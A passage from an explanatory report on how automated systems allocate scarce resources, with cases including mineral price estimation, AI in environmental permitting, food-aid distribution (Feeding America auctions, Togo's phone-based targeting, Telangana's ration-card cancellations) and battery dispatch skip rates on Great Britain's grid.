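| First unit of gas | 100 | 80 |
| Second unit | 60 | 50 |
| Third unit | 30 | 20 |

With three units of gas, the best plan gives two to well 1 and one to well 2, which adds 240 barrels a day. A fourth unit would add another 50 barrels a day, which is the gas's shadow price. These results are easy to check if the table is right, but a well's response to gas changes as its reservoir empties, so the system has to keep updating its estimates.

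ADNOC first used RoboWell on a small group of wells in its offshore Nasr field and has announced plans to extend it to hundreds more. ADNOC and its technology partner, AIQ, claim that the system raises output and reduces gas use. An outsider would need data from similar wells without the system to tell how much of the gain it caused.

### AI estimates of mineral prices

Every mine plan needs a price for what the mine will sell, but some minerals have no reliable price. *Open Price Exploration for National security*, from the US military's research agency DARPA, describes a programme called OPEN to deal with this problem. DARPA says that information on the prices, supply and demand of critical materials is opaque and often flawed. In April 2024 it announced that it had selected companies to develop the technology (*OPEN Program Seeks to Prove Technology Capability for Global Critical Materials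 Market*, 2024).

According to an account from Fudan University, OPEN splits a mineral's market price into four parts: production costs, supply and demand shocks, distortions from unfair competition, and random movement. From these it estimates a "structural price", what the mineral would cost without the distortions. Other contractors forecast supply and demand. Charles River Analytics' *DARPA OPEN* says such forecasting is difficult partly because a new mine takes about 16 years to build.

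Nobody can observe a structural price, which is what a mineral would sell for without distortions. Suppose gallium sells for $400 a kilogram, and one analyst puts its structural price at $500 while another puts it at $450. They disagree about whether distortions have lowered the price by $100 or $50, and no later sale will show who is right. People can still inspect the cost data, but they can't check the estimate against an outcome, as a grid operator can by comparing a demand forecast with actual demand.

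This matters more if governments act on the estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration to use Pentagon AI to set mineral reference prices* reports a plan to use OPEN to set reference prices, starting with four minerals that include gallium and germanium. That is close to producing prices for actual sales, which was not OPEN's original purpose, according to Fudan University. If tariffs then pushed import prices up to the reference price, a $50 error could determine which mines make a profit. The article also reports doubts that such prices would hold.

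Mining companies told S&P Global, an OPEN contractor, that the system could be a welcome new source of information about these markets. Reports differ on who runs it now. According to Tom's Hardware, its transfer to the non-profit Critical Minerals Forum is still a year away, but *Pentagon's AI mineral pricing initiative transitions to nonprofit* (2026) reports that the transfer has already happened.

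### AI in environmental reviews

Before a US federal agency approves a major mine or drilling project, it usually has to study the effects under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is building AI tools for these reviews. PNNL's *PermitAI* says the tools can search past reviews, sort public comments, draft sections with citations, check citations against current regulations and suggest which projects may qualify for an exclusion from full review. PNNL says the tools support expert decisions and don't replace them. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI is entering federal permitting* says mines are among the projects PermitAI is meant to cover.

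It is hard to tell how much agencies already rely on such tools. In October 2026, a PermitAI developer said the team was ready to deploy them in real work, according to ExecutiveGov's *PNNL PermitAI Releases 2 Environmental Review Data Tools*. The US Department of the Interior, which oversees mining and drilling on much federal land, has separately ordered wider use of AI with a "human in the loop", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*. In *Justin Smith Discusses the Use of AI in Permitting Processes with Law360*, a lawyer at the same firm says the lack of detail about how the government uses AI in reviews has caused confusion.

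PNNL and OpenAI tested whether AI agents could draft parts of environmental impact statements, the longest type of NEPA review. PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes 102 cases that 19 experts built from published statements. It calls the results promising and says the systems still need human oversight, but it gives no scores, so an agency can't use it to estimate how many mistakes to expect.

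An earlier test, *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024), put questions about impact statements to language models. Some of the questions were about why the agency had not considered a particular alternative. Answering these takes environmental and legal knowledge. Checking a draft's citations won't reveal a missing alternative, just as checking the two-plant dispatch wouldn't reveal that someone had left out plant C.

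In 2026 conference slides, the US National Association of Environmental Professionals warned that agencies were receiving AI-written reports with invented citations, wrong regulatory references and text that could describe any site. No public report appears to link a confirmed AI error to a named mining or drilling review, but limited disclosure would make such a case hard to find.

Other government bodies have admitted to such errors. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* reports that South Africa withdrew a draft AI policy after critics found that at least six of its 67 sources were invented. The minister responsible said the most likely explanation was that nobody had properly verified AI-generated citations. The EU's cybersecurity agency also admitted that AI had invented sources in its reports, and researchers found that 26 of the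 492 footnotes in one report were wrong. A reviewer who checked 20 of those footnotes at random would have had about a two-in-three chance of finding an error.

In Australia, the Minerals Council, which represents mining companies, asked the government to spend $13 million on AI tools to speed up environmental approvals. In the Biodiversity Council's *Robodebt for the environment* (2026), scientists replied that AI could help with simple tasks but that the law was too vague to automate assessment decisions. (Robodebt was an automated government scheme that unlawfully demanded welfare repayments.) The Minerals Council responded that its proposal would support human decisions, with tools for both the regulator and the company seeking approval (e-mc2.gr, *Using AI to speed up Australia’s environmental approvals risks ‘robodebt-style’ failures*). A government spokesperson said that assessment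 officers, not AI, would always make the decision. But if the applicant uses AI to write the report and the regulator uses AI to summarise it, the officer may approve a mine without anyone having read the evidence closely.

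## Which decisions about food and irrigation water are already automated?

Food shops have to reorder fresh products such as lettuce every day, so large retailers let software calculate many routine orders. In food aid, software runs auctions, ranks recipients and estimates who is poor, and how much control people keep over the results varies widely. One of the worst failures came from a system in the Indian state of Telangana that checked whether families were entitled to subsidised food.

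### How software orders for a shop

For food that keeps, such as pasta, a typical calculation is

order = expected sales until the following order arrives + safety stock − stock in the shop − stock on the way

Suppose a shop sells 12 packets of pasta a day and can order every day, with each order taking two days to arrive. Tomorrow's order will arrive in three days, so today's order, together with the packets already in the shop or on the way, has to cover three days of expected sales, which is 36 packets. The retailer wants another 10 as safety stock, in case sales are higher than expected. With 15 packets in the shop and 12 on the way, the order is 36 + 10 − 15 − 12 = 19.

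Fresh food is harder because leftovers go to waste. Suppose a bag of salad costs the shop $2, sells for $3 and lasts one day. An unsold bag loses $2, while a missed sale loses only $1 of profit. If demand is equally likely to be 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 bags, the average is 40, but the shop should stock only 30. Each bag from the 31st to the 40th has a 60 per cent chance of selling, so stocking it loses an average of $0.20 (0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $2 = −$0.20).

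With 30 bags, the shop runs out three days in five. A manager who keeps seeing an empty shelf may think the program is faulty, although it is following the retailer's own figures. The retailer could decide that a missed sale costs $4, because disappointed customers may go elsewhere. The best stock level would then be 50 bags.

Staff can improve an order when they know something that isn't in the program's data. If the records show 15 packets of pasta but the shop has only three, the order will be 12 packets too small, and anyone who checks the shelf can see the error. Sales records also understate demand when a product sells out. If 50 customers want a bag of salad but the shop stocks only 30, it records 30 sales, and the next forecast may be too low.

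Retailers rarely publish how often staff change these orders, and the figure would be hard to interpret. If staff changed 2 per cent of the two million daily orders in the earlier retail example, they would change 40,000 a day. The unchanged orders may be good, or nobody may have had time to check them. It would be more useful to compare the sales and waste from changed orders with what the original orders would probably have produced.

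### When the ordering systems stopped

On 5 June 2025, United Natural Foods (UNFI), a large American grocery distributor and the biggest supplier to Whole Foods, detected an intrusion into its computers. It had to take offline the systems it used to fulfil and distribute customers' orders, according to The Record, and some shops ran short of food.

MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics (2025) describes a halt of almost 10 days and gives an estimate of at least $350 million in lost sales, plus the extra cost of working by hand. The halt was only partial, since UNFI (2025) said on 13 June that most of its distribution centres were shipping and receiving goods again, with manual workarounds where necessary, while it was still restoring electronic ordering. Grocery Dive reported that the company's sales fell and its operating costs rose.

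The attack provides little evidence about whether automated orders are good ones, because the failure was in the systems that receive and fulfil them. It does show that a large distributor could work by hand, but not well enough to keep every shop supplied. The company's statements don't include the number of orders staff processed manually, so outsiders can't tell how large the shortfall was.

A distributor could run a drill before an emergency to measure how many orders its staff can handle by hand. If a warehouse that normally handles 1,000 orders a day could handle only 200 by hand, managers would know they need a rule for choosing which 200 to supply. They could then decide in advance whether a town's only food shop should come first.

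### Three ways to distribute aid

Charities and governments have used software to distribute aid in ways that leave people with different decisions to make.

| System | What people decide | What software does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding America's auctions, US | How much to bid for each truckload | Collects the bids and finds the winner | Records from years of use |
| 412 Food Rescue's matching program, Pittsburgh | How much each factor matters, and who finally gets the food | Ranks possible recipients | A test on past donations |
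| Novissi's rural payments, Togo | The budget, the target areas and the size of payments | Estimates how poor each phone subscriber is | Surveys and a randomised trial |

#### Bidding for truckloads

Feeding America distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks in the United States. Until 2005, it offered each truckload to the food bank that had received the least relative to need, which it measured mainly by the number of poor people in the area. The food bank had four to six hours to accept, and a refusal counted against its future share as if it had taken the food.

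This method met its own objective almost perfectly. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, found that a food bank with 1 per cent more need received 1.01 per cent more food by weight. But the objective treated all food as roughly equal, and Feeding America didn't know what food banks already had from local donors. For example, it offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which had a warehouse full of them.

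Prendergast, an economist, helped design the replacement, called the Choice System. Food banks bid for truckloads with a made-up currency called shares, in sealed auctions held twice each weekday. The highest bid wins. Every night, Feeding America returns the spent shares to all the food banks in proportion to need. If the food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, one with 2 per cent of the total need gets 200, regardless of how much it spent.

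Several rules protect small food banks. These food banks can borrow shares, or bid jointly with others for a truckload that would be too much for one of them. Food banks can also make negative bids, receiving shares for taking food that nobody wants.

The prices showed that weight had been a poor guide to the food's value. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal sold for as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce, largely because food banks already had so much produce. Food banks with fewer local donors chose more of the cheaper food, and received 66 per cent more of it than they would have under an equal distribution, along with 10 per cent more of the expensive food.

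In a later study, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) estimated that the new distribution made the food 21 per cent more valuable, a gain of $115 million a year. Food donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds. In an early draft with the same title, Prendergast (2015) warned that it was hard to tell how much of that rise the new system had caused.

In *Choice by Design*, another economist, Altmann, analysed 26,617 auctions from 2014 to 2017 and estimated that the benefit was equal to having 32.7 per cent more food. About 88 per cent of food banks were better off. Nearly half of the gain came from offering many truckloads at once. Under the old system, a food bank didn't know when its next offer would come, so it was about three times as willing to accept whatever it got. Altmann had to infer what was in each warehouse from how the food bank bid, and an earlier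 version of the paper put the gain at 17.1 per cent. Both economists find a large benefit, but its size depends on the model.

People still placed the bids in Feeding America's Choice System in November 2025. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) followed a food bank manager in Missouri who won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares. He also wanted baby formula, but it went to a food bank in New York for 40,000 shares, more than he had in his account.

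This automation is easy to check because anyone with the list of bids can see who should have won. Someone who can look in the warehouse still makes the difficult judgement about what a food bank needs.

#### Letting people's models vote

412 Food Rescue matches surplus food from shops and caterers with organisations that can use it, and volunteers deliver it. Its dispatchers used to make every match themselves, and on a busy day each handled more than 100. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, found that 20 per cent of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations, because dispatchers often chose convenient ones.

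The researchers built a matching program with 412 Food Rescue's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Each participant repeatedly chose which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation, given facts such as the travel time, the local poverty rate and when the organisation last received a donation. A model trained on these answers estimated how much weight that person gave to each fact. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who completed this stage, 10 preferred the trained model and five their own rules.

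When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. With three candidates, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. Suppose one model ranks a pantry first, a shelter second and a school club third, while another ranks the shelter first, the club second and the pantry third. The shelter wins with three points, against two for the pantry and one for the club. Participants thought some groups should have more influence than others, and on average gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 per cent, volunteers 19 per cent and donors 11 per cent.

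The researchers tested the program on 1,760 past donations:

| | Dispatchers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median delivery distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |

In a test on old records, the program distributed food more equally without lengthening journeys. The test couldn't show whether the recipient organisations would have accepted the food or whether volunteers would have delivered it, and the researchers had not yet tried the program in daily work. They also left out the people who eat the food, relying on the organisations' staff to represent them.

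Building the program helped 412 Food Rescue understand its own decisions. Staff discovered that some of them favoured medium-sized organisations while others favoured large ones. They had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short journeys, but only some volunteers did.

Dispatchers would still make the final choice from a list of 12 suggested recipients. One staff member explained in *WeBuildAI* that a computer would never know that someone at a particular place loves peaches and makes peach pies. By its own description, Food Rescue Hero, a software platform for food-recovery organisations, also suggests recipients and leaves the decision to people.

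#### Estimating poverty from phone records

Togo's Novissi programme paid cash, not food, but it is one of the best-measured cases of a machine-learning model being used to choose who gets emergency aid. The government started the programme in April 2020, when COVID-19 restrictions had stopped many people from working and left many short of food. The government had no up-to-date register of poor households.

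To extend the payments to rural areas, researchers used satellite images to help find the 100 poorest districts. They then surveyed some phone users about their circumstances and trained a model to predict poverty from patterns of phone use. The programme could afford to pay 29 per cent of people in those districts, so the researchers aimed to find the poorest 29 per cent.

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, measured how well this worked. The model missed more than half of the people who should have qualified, finding 47 of every 100. Choosing people by occupation, the best alternative available to the government, would have found 41, and a random choice about 30. These results relied on a survey-based estimate of poverty, because the phone survey couldn't measure what people consumed.

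Phone data also go out of date. When the researchers used a model or phone records that were about 18 months old, the model's precision fell by 10 to 14 per cent, which removed most of its advantage over choosing by area. The research network J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed* reports that about 15 per cent of households had no mobile phone and so would miss out. It also reports that the model did not unfairly disadvantage women or any ethnic, religious or age group.

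In *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues report a randomised trial which found that the cash improved people's food security. Phone data had helped to choose the recipients, but it couldn't replace asking them whether the money had helped. When the researchers tried to measure the benefit from phone data instead of surveys, they didn't get similar results.

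### How Telangana cancelled ration cards

In India, a ration card gives a poor household access to free or subsidised food. Telangana's government used a system called Samagra Vedika to help decide who was eligible. The state police had first used it to identify criminals.

Samagra Vedika combines records about a person from several government databases. A household may lose its card if, for example, a record shows that one of its members owns a car. The combined records must all belong to the same person, which is hard to establish when many people have similar names. Amnesty International (2024) describes reports that the system had attributed assets such as cars to the wrong people.

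One woman, Bee, lost her access to subsidised food in this way. The system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali, and officials accepted the match. The Pulitzer Center page on the journalists' investigation, which Al Jazeera published in January 2024, reports that Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The government at first said that all of these people were making fraudulent claims. The journalists found that faulty data had caused several thousand wrongful exclusions.

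A household that gets no notice may learn that it has lost its ration card only when it tries to collect food. The Caravan describes a family of six whose ration dealer told them in 2019 that their card had been cancelled, after none of their fingerprints worked. They visited the government office repeatedly without success, and during the COVID-19 lockdown they lived on food handed out locally.

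On 27 April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to physically verify the cancelled cards, which by then numbered more than 1.9 million. According to The News Minute, the court noted that the state had considered 17 parameters, and told the state's most senior official to explain the cancellations. Bee and at least four other women also petitioned the state's High Court. According to The Reporters' Collective, the High Court found two of the petitioners eligible in November 2023, but they still had to wait for the state to issue new cards. Posidex Technologies, the company that runs the system, didn't answer the journalists' questions.

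Jayesh Ranjan, the government's senior official for information technology, defended the system in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*. He said it had filtered out up to 95 per cent of spurious applications, compared with 84 per cent before. He also said that officials made individual checks when the system missed a genuine claimant, and that Al Jazeera had highlighted only one case.

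The investigation had reported thousands of wrongful exclusions, so his last point doesn't answer it. The 95 per cent figure doesn't either, because it measures the share of ineligible people the system catches, not the share of eligible people it rejects. If a million households have cards and 20,000 of them own a car, a system that finds 95 per cent of the car owners catches 19,000. If it also wrongly matches 1 per cent of the other 980,000 to a car, it flags another 9,800. About a third of the households it flags would own no car.

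The error rate in Telangana is still unclear. Several thousand mistakes would be less than 1 per cent of the cancelled cards, but that percentage is the error rate only if someone checked every cancelled card. Not every cancellation points to a faulty algorithm. Indian states and territories have deleted 24.9 million ration cards since 2020 for various reasons, according to Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years*. Amnesty International says the lack of transparency makes such systems extremely difficult to investigate.

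An official could have checked Bee's case simply by asking whether her husband had owned a car, but the state cancelled the card before anyone checked.

### Where people still decide

Farmers generally choose what to plant, and retailers' buyers negotiate with suppliers, even when they use software for advice. Governments decide who is entitled to food aid, but much can depend on the program that applies the rules, as in Telangana.

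Irrigation is more automated on farms than in the river systems that supply them. A controller can open a valve when a sensor shows that the soil is dry, but water rights and decisions by public authorities or groups of farmers usually determine how much water each farm may take. Reservoir operators also follow rules written by people when they release water, and they often use forecasts.

A saving measured at the valve may not leave more water for other users. Suppose a controller cuts the water used on a farm's existing fields from 100 units to 80, and the farmer uses the other 20 to irrigate more land. The farm may grow more food, but it still takes 100 units.

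## Why can a person be unable to tell a good allocation from a bad one?

If ten power plants can each be on or off in every hour of a day, a schedule contains 240 on-off choices, which allows 2<sup>240</sup> possible schedules, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>72</sup>. A computer checking a trillion schedules every second would need more than 10<sup>52</sup> years to check them all. Optimisers such as EUPHEMIA, which is used in Europe's electricity auction, avoid this by ruling out huge groups of schedules at once, but a person can't do that by reading a schedule.

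Common sense doesn't help much, because the choices depend on each other. Suppose the grid needs a plant in the morning and again six hours later. Keeping it running in between burns $300 of fuel an hour, or $1,800 in total, while restarting it would cost $2,500. Leaving it on looks wasteful but saves $700. If a second plant could cover the later period, the first should stop after the morning, unless the second is needed elsewhere to support a third. An operator can find a good reason for every choice in a schedule and still miss a cheaper schedule that changes several choices at once.

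### Schedules that cost almost the same

Two schedules can also be so close in cost that the choice between them hardly matters to consumers but matters a great deal to the plants' owners. Suppose demand is 100 MW for one hour and plant Z supplies 50 MW at $10 per MWh. The rest must come from plant X or plant Y. Each can supply 50 MW at $30 per MWh, but X costs $500 to start and Y costs $505. Assume the market price is $45 per MWh.

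| | X runs | Y runs |
|---|---|---|
| Energy from Z | $500 | $500 |
| Energy from X or Y | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Start-up | $500 | $505 |
| Total cost | $2,500 | $2,505 |
| X's profit | $250 | $0 |
| Y's profit | $0 | $245 |

The totals differ by 0.2 per cent. A solver that stops at an optimality gap of 0.5 per cent may return either schedule, so X's owner earns $250 or nothing depending on where the search stopped. If the solver picks Y, X's owner can't tell from the schedule whether this was chance or someone at the grid operator preferred Y.

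Johnson, Oren and Svoboda (1997), in *Equity and Efficiency of Unit Commitment in Competitive Electricity Markets*, found that schedules with almost the same total cost could give individual power plants very different profits. When one utility owned all the plants, the money stayed in the same company, but they warned that competition made the choice between such schedules important. The schedules they studied came from Lagrangian relaxation, a method that puts prices on shared constraints and adjusts them until the plants' separate schedules nearly fit together.

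Grid operators later moved to mixed-integer programming, which searches similarly to EUPHEMIA and usually gets closer to the best schedule. *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets* (Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, 2008) found that the problem remained unless the solver could finish its search in the time available.

*Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2020) later showed that changing the pricing rule can limit how much money moves between owners when the solver picks one near-equal schedule over another. In the example, X's average cost including start-up is $40 per MWh, and Y's is $40.10. If the market price were $40, X would make no profit whether it ran or not. Y would lose $5 by running, but the market could repay that loss. The solver's choice would still be arbitrary,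 but neither owner would have much reason to care.

### A value choice inside a number

Some allocations are hard to judge because a setting that looks technical contains a decision about who matters. The discount rate is a common example. It determines how much less a planning program counts a cost because the cost comes later:

present value = future cost ÷ (1 + discount rate)<sup>years</sup>

Suppose a mine will leave a clean-up bill of $100 million in 30 years. The program counts that bill as $23.1 million today at a discount rate of 5 per cent, but as only $5.7 million at 10 per cent. If a cleaner way of mining costs $15 million more now and avoids the bill, the program will choose it at 5 per cent and reject it at 10 per cent.

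Each plan is optimal for the discount rate the program used, so checking the arithmetic won't reveal a mistake. A rate of 10 per cent may fairly measure what the company's investors could earn elsewhere, but not what clean land is worth to the people who will live near the mine in 30 years. Koopmans thought society should make such choices. In planning software, though, the discount rate may be one entry in a long list of settings, and the official who approves the mine may never see it.

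### Balancing Great Britain's grid by hand

In Great Britain, battery owners, analysts and the grid operator have argued for years about whether its control room makes good decisions. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) keeps supply equal to demand partly by accepting *offers* to raise output and *bids* to lower it. A battery can fulfil an offer by discharging and a bid by charging. If NESO uses a more expensive action when it could have used a cheaper one, the cheaper one counts as a *skip*.

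Engineers used to send these instructions one at a time. Each took about 40 seconds, according to Waqquas Bukhsh, a lecturer at the University of Strathclyde, in Utility Week's *Opening up balancing to batteries*. At that speed, an engineer could get 100 MW from one large gas plant with a single instruction, but would need almost seven minutes to instruct ten 10 MW batteries. A busy engineer could sensibly choose the gas plant even if the batteries were cheaper.

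In 2023 a trade body claimed that the control room had skipped large batteries 80 per cent of the time between November 2022 and May 2023, costing consumers around £150 million. Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023) also reported a figure of 91 per cent for 2023 from Modo Energy, a firm that analyses the battery market. NESO's predecessor had no agreed measure for determining which figure was right.

### The optimiser of December 2023

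Bukhsh wrote a program called the bulk dispatch optimiser, which went into use in December 2023 as part of the Open Balancing Platform. An engineer enters a requirement, such as 100 MW in 15 minutes. The program reads each unit's price and technical limits, ranks the units from cheapest to most expensive, and proposes a set of instructions. The engineer can send them all at once, or remove some units and run the program again.

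The program soon made an obvious mistake when it accepted battery offers at about £10,000 per MWh several times. The owners had probably set the price that high because they didn't want their batteries to run. The fault could occur when a battery changed output quickly near the boundary between two trading periods. The operator stopped using the program for batteries until it had a fix on 8 January 2024.

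The program then let the control room use far more batteries. NESO's *Skip rates* reports that the daily volume from batteries was 425 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2025 than in the last quarter of 2023, and the number of instructions was 1,347 per cent higher. The average instruction was therefore about 64 per cent smaller. One battery fund manager had already complained to Utility Week that his batteries were getting many more trades, but tiny ones.

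There is some evidence that automation also improved the choices. By Modo Energy's own measure in *Skip rates* (2024), the battery skip rate fell from 90 per cent in December 2023 to 76 per cent in August 2024. For actions that dealt with problems such as full power lines, which engineers still dispatched by hand, it fell only from 97 to 91 per cent. The rate fell more where the optimiser was in use, as you would expect if it was helping. But the actions dispatched by hand are harder for other reasons too, and in March 2024 the operator changed its rules so that it could use batteries for longer at a time.

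### How NESO counts skips

After another open letter from battery owners in 2024, NESO promised to publish a definition of skips and a method for counting them, as Current±'s *NESO publishes plan to improve battery skip rates* reported. The consultancy LCP Delta developed the method. For each five-minute period, it removes bids and offers that the control room couldn't have used, then ranks the rest by price. The skip rate is

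energy from cheaper actions that NESO skipped ÷ energy it would have used in strict price order

Suppose the control room needs 30 MWh. Two batteries offer 10 MWh each, one at £60 per MWh and the other at £80, and a gas plant offers 30 MWh at £100. Taking the cheapest offers first, the control room would use both batteries and take 10 MWh from the gas plant. If it uses only the cheaper battery and takes 20 MWh from the gas plant, it has skipped 10 of the 30 MWh. The skip rate is 33 per cent and the extra cost is £200.

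Now suppose the control room also uses 170 MWh in that period to protect overloaded power lines. NESO's second version of the skip rate includes these actions in the total and assumes they were all in price order. It gives a skip rate of 10 ÷ 200, or 5 per cent, for the same decisions.

Real figures vary just as much. Modo Energy's *Skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism* (2025) put the skip rate for all technologies from 1 January to 17 March 2025 at 80 per cent before any exclusions. After five stages of exclusions, the rate was 56 per cent without the actions for power lines and similar problems, or 8 per cent with them. NESO has since adjusted the method and, according to the notes to its *skip rate in merit all balancing mechanism august 2026*, reissued all its data twice to correct errors. Its current figures for January to March 2025 are between 38 and 43 per cent, rather than 56.

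The exclusions are reasonable in principle, since it would be unfair to count a battery as skipped if using it would have overloaded a line. But NESO says it can't publish its data on constraints because they are sensitive and market rules restrict their release. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* adds that old contracts prevent NESO from publishing when certain pumped-storage plants, which store energy by pumping water uphill, are on special duties. Outsiders can therefore recalculate the published rate but can't fully check the exclusions.

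### Why skips remain

NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum 28 January 2026 Summary and Next Steps* (2026) puts the lowest possible skip rate at about 21 per cent, partly because the method treats some pumped-storage plants as available when they are being used for another job.

Some of the remaining skips come from the way the control room divides its work. It groups units into zones such as North, South, Wind and Battery, partly to keep the workload manageable. Suppose an engineer needs 100 MW and asks for half from the battery zone and half from a zone with gas plants. The optimiser can choose the cheapest 50 MW of batteries, but the next battery may still be cheaper than the gas, in which case the control room skips it even though the optimiser made no error.

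NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*, a study that ended in April 2026, found that zones and reserve contracts both had a strong effect on skip rates. A reserve contract can require the control room to hold a cheap unit back for an emergency. Differences between individual operators had only a weak effect, though NESO warned that this analysis had clear limitations. If the analysis is right, telling operators to be more careful wouldn't prevent many skips.

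The study tested 25 possible causes and compared more than 8,000 combinations of causal models, but its results on how the causes work together were inconclusive. NESO has the control room's records and can question the engineers, but still can't fully explain why the control room passes over cheaper units. A battery owner with only the published data has much less chance of explaining a particular skip.

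### Did dispatch improve?

NESO aimed for an average skip rate of 30 per cent across all technologies in the first half of 2026, and its *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) gives the result as 31 per cent. That was a clear improvement on January to May 2025, when the monthly rate was between 38 and 43 per cent, according to Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues (2026) in *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy*. They credit better control-room tools for the improvement.

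The evidence on batteries is more mixed. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* reports that skip rates fell from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but NESO's figures for July show no improvement. In *ME BESS GB* (2026), Modo Energy argues that dispatch got worse.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Battery skip rate, January to June | 49% | 38% |
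| Battery skip rate, July | About 44% | About 44% |
| Battery energy used in price order, July | 77 GWh | 208 GWh |
| Share of competitively priced battery offers accepted, August (Modo Energy) | 12% | 5% |

According to NESO, the control room used almost three times as much cheap battery energy in July 2026 as a year earlier. But it also skipped almost three times as much, so the skip rate stayed the same. NESO suggests that engineers may have committed slower plants early to be safe and kept batteries in reserve, then found that conditions had changed.

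In July, NESO counted 111 GWh of battery offers that it should have used and skipped 50 GWh of them, so it used 55 per cent. Modo Energy's figure is only 5 per cent, so it must measure something different. That figure would make sense if Modo Energy counts every battery offer cheaper than gas, including those that the control room didn't need.

For example, suppose batteries offer 100 MWh at a lower price than gas. The control room needs 18 MWh and takes 10 MWh from batteries and 8 MWh from gas. It has accepted 10 per cent of the cheaper battery offers, and its skip rate is 8 ÷ 18, or 44 per cent. A year later, batteries offer 200 MWh and nothing else has changed. The share of battery offers accepted falls to 5 per cent, but the skip rate is still 44 per cent. The battery owners' chances of being accepted have halved, even though NESO's choices are no worse.

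This is close to what happened last summer. Batteries offered more than twice as much energy as in summer 2025, but NESO accepted almost the same amount, according to Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026). This is consistent with NESO using more battery energy overall, because most of what it used in July 2026 came from bids, when batteries were charging. Many owners now charge cheaply through the balancing market and sell the power elsewhere.

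Modo Energy's strongest evidence is that battery offers in August were on average £35 per MWh cheaper than gas. With a difference that large, some of the unused offers were probably worth taking. But an average can't show whether a particular battery had enough charge left, or whether the power lines had room to carry its electricity.

Automation has clearly let the control room use more batteries than engineers could have instructed by hand, and it probably removed some of the old preference for large plants. It is much harder to say how close the control room now comes to the cheapest safe choice. NESO didn't keep the data needed to calculate its skip rate, the official measure, for any period before December 2024. That was a year after the optimiser started, so the skip rate can't show how much difference the optimiser made when it was introduced.

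Later comparisons may also be difficult. A change to the grid's rules, due by 5 November 2026, will give the control room better information about how much energy each battery can deliver. NESO will also use this information to decide which batteries count as available, so the skip rate could fall even if the control room's decisions don't improve.

The target also involves a value choice. Some companies wanted NESO to aim for equal skip rates across technologies, or to include carbon emissions. In *Skip Rate Reduction Target*, Dyke (2026) declined both on NESO's behalf, saying that its licence requires it to run the grid economically and that prices should already include the cost of carbon. Someone who thinks carbon prices are too low could accept every number in NESO's reports and still think the control room chose the wrong plant.

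### What the skips cost

NESO estimated the cost by comparing what it paid with what it would have paid in strict price order. LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) repeated the calculation independently and got the same figure of £26.56 million for January to September 2025, or £2.95 million a month. That monthly average is about 1 per cent of the £302 million that balancing the grid cost in July 2026.

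LCP Delta took NESO's volumes and prices as correct, so the matching results confirm only the arithmetic. LCP Delta thinks the estimate is probably too high for the skips it covers. The estimate assumes that engineers knew exactly how much energy they would need, and it treats each five-minute period separately. A battery with ten minutes of charge left could count as skipped in many periods, although it could have run in only two. When NESO limited each battery to the equivalent of one full charge and discharge a day, the estimated cost fell by about a quarter.

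Because of skipped offers, batteries received £6.5 million less over the nine months than they would have in strict price order. Large, efficient gas plants also received £2.3 million less, while smaller gas units gained. Pumped storage gained the most, receiving £10.9 million more, so the winners differed somewhat from those battery owners had complained about.

The estimate leaves out actions to deal with full power lines, and these involve much larger sums. A skip can be the right decision in these cases. Suppose a battery in Scotland plans to sell 10 MWh while the lines to England are full. NESO can pay it £20 per MWh not to, or pay a nearby wind farm £70 per MWh to produce less. The battery is cheaper, so NESO pays it £200. But the battery still has its energy, and half an hour later it plans to sell again. If the lines stay full for six half-hours, NESO may pay it six times, or £1,200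 in total. If NESO had instead paid the wind farm £700 in the first half-hour, the battery would have sold its energy and been empty afterwards.

Kirk Wilson and colleagues estimate that these repeated payments added between £58.2 million and £97.9 million to balancing costs in 2025. They call the owners' behaviour a rational response to the incentives. An engineer who breaks the cycle by passing over the battery may save money, but NESO records the decision as a skip.

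One option on NESO's shortlist is to make this the normal practice, by turning down generators before batteries when the lines out of an area are full, even if the batteries are cheaper to turn down at that moment. NESO has scheduled a consultation on the shortlist for 29 October to 26 November 2026.

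## What can go wrong when many automated systems interact?

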